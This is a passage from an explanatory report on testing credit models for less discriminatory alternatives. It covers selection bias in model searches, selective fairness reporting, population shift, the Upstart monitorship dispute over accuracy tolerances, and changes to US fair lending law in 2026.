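If the firm compares 100 such alternatives with its baseline and the errors in those comparisons are independent, the luckiest alternative will on average appear about 2.5 standard errors better. Its gap will look 5 points smaller than the baseline's, although none of the alternatives is any better. In practice the errors are correlated, because every comparison includes the same error in measuring the baseline's gap. If each pair of models disagrees about 10% of people, the expected false improvement is about 3.5 points.

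Small groups make the problem worse. If only 100 of the 1,000 people belong to group B, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, and the luckiest of 100 independent alternatives looks about 8 points better. With 50,000 people in each group, that alternative looks only half a point better.

When the models' true gaps differ, part of the improvement is real. If true gaps and errors both follow bell curves, the real share of a model's measured advantage over the average model is

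(variance of true gaps) / (variance of true gaps + variance of errors).

If the true gaps and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 1.4 points across models, the best of 100 models looks 5 points better than average but is really about 2.5 points better. The firm should still choose that model, but it should expect a larger gap in use than it measured. Hays and colleagues note that a smaller data set leaves more models that perform well and also makes measurement noisier. A search can therefore appear to help most when the data set is small, even though its results are least reliable then.

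The simplest remedy is for the firm to test only its chosen model on a third set of records. This works only once, because if the firm dislikes the result and picks another model, the third set has influenced the choice and the bias returns.

### Selective reporting

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this problem discrimination hacking, or D-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In D-hacking, a developer searches many models and picks one that looks fair in a particular sample but isn't fair to the people it will later be used on. A developer can do this in good faith, by testing fairness on only one split of the data. A firm can also do it deliberately, to avoid paying for a thorough search or giving up accuracy.

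To demonstrate the problem, Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model with Fairlearn, the package that limits the gap during training. They used 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area and the 1,000 German loan records, and compared men's and women's selection rates. They split each data set at random ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives each model's average gap and its gap on the split where logistic regression did best. A support vector machine is a model that separates the two outcomes by the widest possible margin.

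| | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one division | German, average | German, one division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression has about twice the average gap of the other models, but a developer who reported only that one division of the data could present it as the fairest of the four. The German result is weaker evidence of a hidden difference, because the four averages are within about a point of each other. Each German test set also had only 200 people. If each group had 100 people and the selection rate was 70%, a single measured gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a measured gap of 0.8 points does little to establish the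 size of the true gap.

The researchers found the same pattern with neural networks, and with a training method that aims to protect subgroups such as black women as well as whole groups. With that method, logistic regression had a gap of less than 1 point on the first of five divisions of the German data, but its average gap was nearly 10 points, the largest of the four.

A firm can also mislead people by choosing a convenient measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes developers who report the measures on which a model does well and suppress the others, or who add sensitive attributes to the analysis or remove them. The bank's alternative model in the first section has no gap in selection rates but an 8-point gap in true positive rates. The bank could advertise the first figure and leave out the second. More data wouldn't correct this, because both figures are accurate.

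### Checks on reported fairness

Black, Gillis and Hall want developers to check fairness as carefully as they already check accuracy. At a minimum, a developer would repeat the fairness test on several splits of the data and report a confidence interval for the gap. Firms would also record every analysis they ran and register their planned fairness test in advance. A vendor whose customers serve different populations would give each customer a simple tool for testing the model on its own applicants.

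One proposal for regulated fields such as lending is a "discrimination stress test," in which a regulator applies the model to a hypothetical population that the firm hasn't seen, so that the firm can't tune its model to the test. But developers have overfit even to hidden test sets in accuracy competitions, so the regulator would have to update the population regularly or use several.

Repeated division is the easiest of these remedies, but it adds no new people. If the women in a sample of 1,000 happen to be unusually creditworthy, they will still be so across all ten divisions. Registration and a complete record address selective reporting more directly, because they let a reader see how many models the firm tried before it found the one it reports.

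Courts usually expect a plaintiff to show that a disparity is statistically significant, which protects firms from claims based on chance. Black, Gillis and Hall see an imbalance here and argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. They found that federal guidance on AI asked for robust performance and safety but did not clearly ask for robust fairness.

### Why a court has to project

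Plaintiffs can benefit from the same bias. A plaintiff who proposes an alternative model may have data on everyone the firm has already judged, and can search for a model that looks good on exactly those people.

The first proposition of Laufer and colleagues gives the extreme case, a useless rule with perfect accuracy on older data and no gap on newer data. The proposition involves two data sets because a court can't easily measure accuracy and the gap on the same records. Measuring accuracy requires outcomes, and the firm has reliable outcomes only in its development data. The court might prefer to measure the gap on the people the firm has judged since then.

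No judge would accept that rule, and Laufer and colleagues say their observation isn't deep. But many ordinary models also memorise their training data to some extent, so there is no clear line between a useless rule and a real model. A stricter numerical threshold on existing data wouldn't help, because a flexible enough rule could meet it too.

This is why Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm by its *projected* accuracy and gaps. Developers normally make such projections with held-out data. A court usually has none, because the plaintiff could have used any of the available records to build or choose the alternative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court has to apply a standard of reasonableness, which depends partly on how complex the alternative is compared with the original. They accept measured performance as a guide for models of the same type, but they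 see no general rule for models of different types and would leave those comparisons to be decided case by case.

A court could create held-out data by having the plaintiff submit a final model and then running it on later loan applicants. The court could measure the gap as soon as enough people had applied. Measuring accuracy would take much longer, since the court would have to wait to see whether the loans were repaid.

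It is also unclear which data the projection should use. Suppose a firm finds two models with the same projected accuracy and gap, and deploys one arbitrarily. A year later, data on the new applicants suggest that the other model has a smaller gap. If a plaintiff can rely on the new data, the firm may be liable for something it couldn't have known. The plaintiff could also D-hack by searching the many models that looked identical before deployment, since some of them will look better afterwards.

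Laufer and colleagues argue that the data a court should use depends on the purpose of the case. The court should use only data from before deployment if it is deciding whether the firm did something wrong or trying to encourage firms to search for fairer models in advance. It should use all available data if it is trying to improve future decisions, because the other model probably does have a smaller gap. A court that wants to do both has to choose which data to use, and Laufer and colleagues don't try to resolve that conflict.

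### When the applicants change

Held-out data from the old population can't show how a model will treat a new one. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed applicants in both group A and group B. If half of each group is salaried, the model approves 60% of both groups and has no gap. The bank then expands into a region where half of group A but only a quarter of group B is salaried. There the same model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 10 points.

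In this example, the applicants' features changed. The groups' sizes or base rates can also change, and so can the relationship between features and outcomes, for instance if a recession makes self-employed borrowers riskier.

Black, Gillis and Hall tested two changes of this kind, again using Fairlearn to train models with a small gap between men and women. They trained mortgage models on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. They also trained models to predict income in California and applied them to Tennessee.

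| | Gap, original → new population | Accuracy, original → new population |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, logistic regression | 8.7 → 30.6 points | 81.9% → 91.8% |
| Mortgages, decision tree | 6.8 → 12.1 | 89.0% → 90.1% |
| Mortgages, random forest | 1.0 → 5.9 | 91.3% → 94.7% |
| Mortgages, support vector machine | 1.1 → 2.7 | 91.3% → 92.9% |
| Income, logistic regression | 3.5 → 9.7 | 79.0% → 77.9% |
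| Income, decision tree | 7.8 → 10.2 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| Income, random forest | 8.8 → 12.7 | 80.3% → 77.1% |
| Income, support vector machine | 3.3 → 11.5 | 78.5% → 76.3% |

The gap widened in all eight comparisons. In both experiments, the model with the smallest gap in the original population didn't have the smallest gap in the new one. Accuracy rose for all four mortgage models, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the models were doing better.

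The income results, which come from a Californian test set of almost 10,000 people, are stronger evidence than the mortgage results. Judging by the accuracy figures, the Suffolk County test set appears to have had only about 127 people, so a measured gap of 1 point there could easily be luck, and some of the widening may be too.

Black, Gillis and Hall cite a larger study by Ding and colleagues (2021), who varied the state and the year in census data and found that accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse. They also cite Giguere and colleagues (2022), who found that common fairness packages, including Fairlearn, largely failed to keep a gap small after the population changed.

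A model can itself cause such a change. If a healthcare system prevents hospital stays among the patients it selects, the population it scores a few years later will be different. Training methods designed to keep the gap small across many populations have practical drawbacks. Some require data from the new population or a full causal model of how the data arise. Others guard against so many possible changes that they lose more accuracy than necessary.

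### Outcomes the firm never sees

A firm that switches models can miss a loss of accuracy because it has no outcomes for the people it used to reject. If the bank in the first section adopts the alternative model, it approves 48 people in group B whom the baseline rejected. A real bank would have to base its estimate that half of them will repay on applicants it had approved, who may differ from these 48 in ways the data don't include.

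If only 40% of the 48 repay, each approval lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.2, and the bank's accuracy falls by about 1 point. The first results after the switch would still look like a complete success, because the gap would close as planned and the bank would see the drop in accuracy only as the loans came due. It would never learn how many of the 48 people it now rejects in group A would have repaid.

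Coston and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes. A bank could also approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and see who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

Missing outcomes also limit what a firm can prove about its search. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues requires only selection rates to measure the gap, but they assume that every model in the search already meets the firm's business needs. The firm needs outcomes to check this assumption, and Hays and colleagues leave the problem of missing outcomes to future work.

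### Estimating what is possible from small models

A plaintiff who lacks the firm's model or most of its data can't run many of these checks. The small-model method in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* is meant for this situation. It relies on a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how performance improves as a model and its training data grow.

The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the sizes of the firm's model and training set. The firm would have to provide all of this except perhaps the test data, which both sides should already have from earlier stages of the case. The plaintiff fits the formula to the small models with the lowest loss for their gap, using several model and sample sizes if the budget allows. The plaintiff then enters the two size estimates into the formula to get a curve to compare with the firm's model.

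Let Δ be the gap in average scores, N the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of training records. The formula for the lowest loss at each gap is

loss(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(Δ).

The last term gives the curve its shape. With m = C₇ − Δ, it is

s(Δ) = −C₅[C₆ log(1 − m) + (1 − C₆) log m] + (C₅/2)[C₆m/(1 − m) + (1 − C₆)(1 − m)/m].

The plaintiff estimates the seven constants from the small models. Suppose the firm's model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 12 points, and the curve for its size reaches the same loss at a gap of 7 points. A model with the same loss and a gap 5 points smaller should then be possible.

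The researchers derived the formula by imagining artificial populations in which group membership has a stronger or weaker effect on outcomes. They used the best unconstrained model for one of these populations in place of the best model with a particular gap in the real population. This let them avoid solving a separate constrained problem for every gap.

They tested the formula on 10,000 simulated people with 20 features each. Two of the features determined group membership, which broke the theory's assumption that features and group are unrelated. They trained networks of several sizes at each of 100 penalty weights, three times per setting. With a single set of constants, the formula produced curves close to the measured ones at every network size.

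This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers used no real data and varied only the size of the model, so they didn't test how the curve changes with more training data. They also found that many sets of constants fit the same results. Curves that agree for small models could still diverge for a large one, and the plaintiff needs the estimate for a large model. With seven constants to fit, training the minimum of seven models would leave none to check the fit, and the paper recommends training more.

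The paper calls the method conservative because better models than those the plaintiff finds may exist, so an alternative could be even less discriminatory than the curve suggests. This would be right if the plaintiff could measure loss and gap exactly. On a limited test set, however, the models that define the curve are selected partly because they scored well by chance. The curve may then be too low and suggest an alternative that doesn't exist. The paper also suggests that a plaintiff may want to fit the curve below all the measured points, which would add to this error. It gives no confidence interval for the curve and leaves that to future work.

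The researchers don't know whether a court would accept a curve in place of an actual model. If it didn't, they hope the plaintiff could use the estimate to support a request for access to the firm's model and data.

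## What counts as comparable accuracy in lending and in law

Suppose a lender has tested two models on enough new applicants to trust the results, and the model with the smaller gap between groups is slightly less accurate. Whether that model counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose. Neither American courts nor regulators have set a limit for lending, so lenders set their own. Some accept a loss of 1–2% and others accept none, so the same model can qualify under one lender's policy but not another's.

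### How lenders search and what they accept

Most people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said their firm's main way to reduce a disparity was *drop-one analysis*, which removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. A model with 50 features therefore yields only 50 alternatives. A former regulator said companies seldom do more than remove or change features. One engineer said drop-one analysis no longer works, probably because a complex model can recover much of the information in a removed feature from the others.

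At one extreme, a few firms train thousands of models and accept a 1–2% loss. At the other, the former regulator knew of several companies that tolerated no change in performance and defended this by citing their profits. One lawyer's firm often didn't test at all if a model used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify such a model as common practice.

The effect of a tolerance also depends on the measure it applies to. Some firms use accuracy or AUC, some forecast the dollars they would lose, and others use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* (KS), the largest difference between the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters who score below any one cutoff. KS ranges from 0, when scores don't separate the two groups, to 1, when they separate them perfectly. One vendor described modellers with a baseline KS of 0.50 who would reject alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. A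 firm with a 2% tolerance would accept the first. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the law firm that monitored the online lender Upstart, gives 5% as an example of a limit on the drop in KS, which would admit the first two. The unit matters too, since a tolerance of two percentage points would let KS fall to 0.48, while a tolerance of 2% of the baseline would let it fall only to 0.49.

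In most firms, the business side decides whether to adopt an alternative model, with advice from the fair lending team. An executive can reject an alternative as not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said that firms nearly always set their tolerance for lost accuracy ad hoc, after arguments between the staff responsible for performance and those responsible for fairness. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

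Two vendors considered it inconsistent that a firm may let a model's performance drift down by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse the same loss in exchange for a smaller gap between groups. This is a good reply to a firm that calls every loss unacceptable, but it doesn't prove that the loss is harmless. A firm may tolerate drift only because retraining is expensive, and the loss from a fairer model would add to the drift.

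Some firms also have an easier way to clear a model. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate and treats the model as low risk if the predictions don't widen the difference between groups. This test shows whether the predictions match base rates but not whether another model would have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues found that different base rates alone seldom make a gap unavoidable for a model that still makes many mistakes.

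Lenders usually measure racial gaps using estimates of applicants' race, because outside mortgages they generally don't have self-reported data. Many base these estimates on surname and address. Most lenders test only for gaps by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics.

The 35 participants aren't a representative sample. They included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the federal rule of April 2026. The interviews are good evidence that practice varies widely, but not of what share of lenders use each tolerance.

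### What a point of accuracy is worth

A tolerance in points of accuracy is a poor guide to what an alternative model would cost a lender, because approving someone who defaults loses more money than rejecting someone who would have repaid. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun used the rule of thumb that three good loans make up for one default. For the bank in the first section, one point of accuracy is ten decisions. The bank approves 530 people who repay and 90 who default, so by this rule it earns the equivalent of 530 − 3 × 90 = 260 good loans.

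| Change from the baseline | Accuracy | Profit, in good loans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 260 |
| Approves 10 more defaulters | 79% | 230 |
| Rejects 10 more good borrowers | 79% | 250 |
| Approves 10 more of each | 80% | 240 |
| Rejects 10 more of each | 80% | 280 |

A one-point loss of accuracy costs this bank 12% of its profit if it comes from extra defaults, but only 4% if it comes from missed customers. In the fourth row, profit falls by 8% even though accuracy doesn't change. A lender that limits only the loss of accuracy could therefore accept an expensive alternative and reject a cheaper one. The bank's alternative model from the first section passes either test, because it results in the same number of loans and the same expected number of defaults as the baseline.

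One lawyer in the interviews thought a firm had no obligation to adopt a less discriminatory model that would lose money. Under that standard, a profit forecast is more relevant than accuracy, but a firm can also adjust the forecast more easily, because it depends on assumptions about interest, recoveries and future customers.

### How the law has described an adequate alternative

Courts and agencies have used different phrases for how well an alternative must perform. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court required it to be "equally effective." The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) declined to use that phrase in its 2013 rule on housing discrimination and asked only whether another practice could serve the same interests with less discriminatory effect. Examination procedures for bank regulators use the phrase "approximately equally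 effective." Courts that require an alternative to be "equally effective" may not mean it literally. One federal court took the phrase to mean equivalent or comparable "rather than identical."

Relman Colfax knew of no court decision about a search like the one at Upstart. The closest comparison in its report is *banding*, the practice of treating employment test scores within a certain range as equal. Federal appeals courts have accepted banding, reasoning that small differences in scores may be meaningless. The comparison supports ignoring some measured differences in accuracy, but it doesn't determine how large those differences can be.

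Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, list three thresholds that lenders use in practice:

- The alternative is within one or two percentage points of the baseline on the firm's chosen measure.
- Its performance is within the confidence interval for the baseline's performance.
- It is less accurate than the current model but still better than an earlier version.

The third can be the most generous. If a lender's accuracy rose from 76% to 80% when it last replaced its model, an alternative at 77% would qualify.

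*Algorithmic UDAP* also considers a different kind of rule, which would let a lender give up more accuracy for a larger reduction in the selection-rate gap. The rule is based on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices (UDAP). A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The paper expresses this balancing as a minimum ratio of gap reduction to lost accuracy. The strictest version requires the gap to shrink by at least four points for each point of accuracy lost, and the most lenient requires at least one point.

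The researchers trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three data sets and compared the exchange-rate rule with fixed tolerances of up to two points. On Adult, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points and lost less than a point of accuracy. It qualified under the more lenient fixed tolerances but not under any exchange rate. On German Credit, some models almost removed the gap but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, so they could qualify only under an exchange rate. On the mortgage data, where the researchers had deliberately chosen a baseline that other models could beat, one alternative was both more accurate and less discriminatory, so the choice of rule didn't matter.

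The simulations are useful illustrations of the rules, but they aren't precise estimates of what lenders could achieve. The researchers measured all the models on one held-out set per data set and then picked the examples, so some of the apparent gains may be luck. They also describe their interpretations of the law as possible, not settled. The results do show why a fixed tolerance can be a bad rule, since it can allow a model that loses accuracy for almost no benefit and exclude one that removes nearly all of the gap.

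### The dispute over Upstart's model

The most detailed public evidence from a working lender comes from Upstart, whose platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020, two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. All three agreed to make Relman Colfax an independent monitor.

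The monitor compared groups by the *adverse impact ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by another's, and looked for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90. For example, if white applicants had a 60% approval rate, the monitor would look for alternatives if another group's rate was below 54%. Black, Hispanic and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90.

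The monitor's search was much broader than drop-one analysis. It used an optimisation program to try many combinations of features, and it also adjusted the settings that govern training. The monitor would recommend an alternative only if the model also met normal validation standards and didn't create a significant new disparity for another group. Even with these requirements, the search found a model with a smaller disparity for Black applicants that the monitor thought would probably have been a viable alternative.

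The parties couldn't agree on how much accuracy such a model may lose. Upstart measures its model with a confidential error score, which covers defaults and early repayments because both affect an investor's cash flow. To compute the score, it divides its past loans into parts, tests the model on each part after training it on all the others, and averages the results.

The monitor calculated how much this average would vary by chance. With five parts, the standard error was 10 points, so a new set of similar data had about a 68% chance of giving an average within 10 points of the original. The monitor called this range the *uncertainty interval* and proposed treating any alternative with an average inside it as comparable. It reasoned that Upstart already accepts performance anywhere in this range whenever it puts a model into use.

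Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. The invented scores below show how the methods can give different results.

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 478 | 499 | 507 | 519 | 537 | 508 |

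The baseline's average has a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative, which is only 8 points worse. But the alternative is worse on every part, by between 7 and 9 points. The average difference has a standard error of 0.4 points, so under Upstart's method the alternative is clearly less accurate.

Upstart has the better statistical argument about which model is more accurate, because most of the variation in the baseline's score comes from some parts of the data being harder to predict than others, which affects both models. The width of the monitor's interval also depends on how much testing a lender does, not on what its business needs. With 15 parts instead of five, the monitor calculated an interval of about 5 points, though it considered that too narrow because the results weren't independent. A lender with a hundred times as many loans would have an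 interval about a tenth as wide, and so a much smaller tolerance, even if a point of error cost it the same per loan.

The monitor reasonably replies that a statistically clear difference can still be too small to matter once the model is in use. To test this, it trained two models on about four years of loans from before December 2018, one of which had a smaller disparity for Black borrowers. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, its error was only 0.4 points higher, and it did better than the other model on two of five subsets of those loans.

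This is some of the best evidence that a measured loss of accuracy can almost disappear on new borrowers, but it comes from one experiment on a single quarter of loans. The models used Upstart's features but a simpler set-up than its real system. Relman Colfax acknowledges that it chose which features to remove using data up to early 2021, which included the test period and so gave the fairer model some advantage. All the loans had gone to people Upstart approved, so the test left out the applicants whose decisions a new model would be most likely to change.

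According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report in the series, a fairer model would probably have benefited Upstart directly but would also have affected the banks and investors who fund its loans, which could have hurt Upstart. At predicting default alone, the fairer model was practically indistinguishable from the baseline. The loss of performance therefore depended partly on also counting early repayment, which reduces an investor's income but isn't a failure by the borrower.

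Upstart argued that it can give up less accuracy than an ordinary bank, because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. It rejected the proposed tolerance, and the two sides never agreed on another. It did adopt nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. In a press release, Upstart said its own alternative could substantially reduce disparities in approvals, but the monitor didn't verify this.

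The monitor warned that a firm requiring an alternative to match the baseline exactly would rarely, if ever, adopt one, and that even an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing." It explained that developers tune the baseline to score well on a particular measure, so an alternative will often score lower on it. Relman Colfax says some trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common in its experience. This qualifies the claim by Black, Koepke and colleagues that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. A firm with a strict tolerance and a well-tuned baseline may not find one, even if it could find a model whose extra errors would make little difference to its business.

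### Where lenders can use group membership

Both the tolerance and American law limit a search. The law prohibits *disparate treatment*, which includes making a credit decision because of someone's race or sex. Relman Colfax explains that, with narrow exceptions, a lender can't use a protected characteristic as a variable in a credit model. It also can't use a *close proxy*, a variable that helps the model only or mostly because it is correlated with such a characteristic. The legal risk depends on when group data enter the process.

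| Use of group data | Example | Position in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a finished model | Comparing approval rates | Routine at large lenders |
| Choosing among finished models | Retraining, drop-one analysis | Some firms' lawyers have approved it |
| Adjusting a model during training | Adversarial debiasing, Fairlearn | Many firms avoid it, but some use it |
| Deciding individual applications | A separate cutoff for each group | Generally prohibited |

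The requirement in the last row rules out the methods that, in theory, lose the least accuracy. In the example with two groups and known probabilities, closing the gap lowered accuracy by 1.25 points with separate cutoffs and by 8.75 points without them. The small losses that Dai and colleagues calculated also depend on separate cutoffs, so a lender that follows the law should expect to lose more accuracy.

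Menon and Williamson's rule estimates group membership from other features instead of using it directly. But an estimate of race would be useful only because of its link to race, so a lender that added one to its model would probably be using a close proxy for race.

Training methods are the most contested. A model trained with adversarial debiasing or Fairlearn's limits on the gap doesn't need an applicant's race as an input when it makes a decision, but race influences how the model weighs everything else. Participants in *The Fair Lending Model* said that regulators had not fully approved such methods. One engineer's firm used a related technique anyway and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis. Upstart also says it uses adversarial debiasing. Relman Colfax, citing a 2023 overview by the research organisation FinRegLab, describes it as a way to reduce disparities while maintaining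 performance. But because of the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it for this purpose only when the adverse impact ratio was below 0.80, and a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

A lender can still vary the features, training records, settings and type of model, as in the earlier retraining experiments, and use group data only to compare the results. Drop-one analysis leaves out many of these options, so a lender that uses only this method and finds no alternative has weak evidence that none exists.

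Lenders can also redesign a feature without using any applicant's race. Before the monitoring began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It then adjusted these incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges. This adjustment still used the racial makeup of colleges. It is less clear how courts would treat such an adjustment than how they would treat a separate cutoff for each race.

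The main exception to the ban on using group membership was the *special purpose credit program*, which offers credit to a disadvantaged group that would otherwise get none or get it on worse terms. Regulators allowed these programs to select participants by characteristics such as race or sex. During the dispute, Upstart proposed one with lower interest rates based on where applicants lived, but the monitor and the advocacy organisations declined to endorse it. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that the April 2026 rule prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by race, sex or religion. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs.

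### US law in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law in lending. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing the "effects test" for disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The new rule, which took effect on July 21, adopts the position that the Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact in regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

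*The Fair Lending Model* notes that courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's contrary interpretation. A lender that stopped looking for alternatives could still face a claim if a court rejected the rule.

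Courts already have the chance to do so. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts. They also object to its limits on special purpose credit programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Their lawsuit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

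Other federal regulators have taken positions similar to the CFPB's. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The FTC had used consumer protection law to challenge discrimination in a 2022 case against the car dealer Passport. The CFPB tried something similar, but a federal court threw out its guidance in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices, so *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests that states could use the balancing approach even if federal agencies don't. However, seven states exempt most lenders from these laws.

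Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims, and a change to Regulation B doesn't affect that decision. Whether a less accurate model counts as an adequate alternative can therefore still matter in a federal mortgage case. In a personal loan case, the lender can first argue that the claim isn't allowed at all.

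Several states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They say that disparate impact protections remain enforceable and that federal agencies can't use rules or memoranda to rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance explains their view of existing law and creates no new obligations. Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators have also passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

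New Jersey has gone further with a detailed regulation. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted the regulation on December 15, 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the regulation as the association presents it. State officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. In housing and home lending, the business would have to prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. That burden would be heavier than the duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues propose, since a reasonable search can miss a model that exists. The association also says that a person could rely on national or census statistics instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and wouldn't have to show that a gap was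 large or statistically significant.

The association argues that the safest way for a lender to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It claims that the regulation violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and conflicts with federal law. Its argument is strongest against separate cutoffs or a model that uses race to decide applications. It is weaker against a lender that trains models without group data and uses the measured gaps only to choose between them, because that lender applies the same model to everyone. No judge had ruled on the claims when Romero reported on them.

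These changes could affect how much lenders search even before the courts decide. The lawyers and vendors in *The Fair Lending Model* said that regulators' examinations, more than the risk of lawsuits, led firms to look for alternatives and document the results. One lawyer added that testing when the law doesn't require it can create legal risk, because a firm may produce evidence of a disparity that it then doesn't fix. A national lender now has less reason to search in most of the country, but it may still need a documented search and a defensible accuracy tolerance when it lends to customers in New Jersey.
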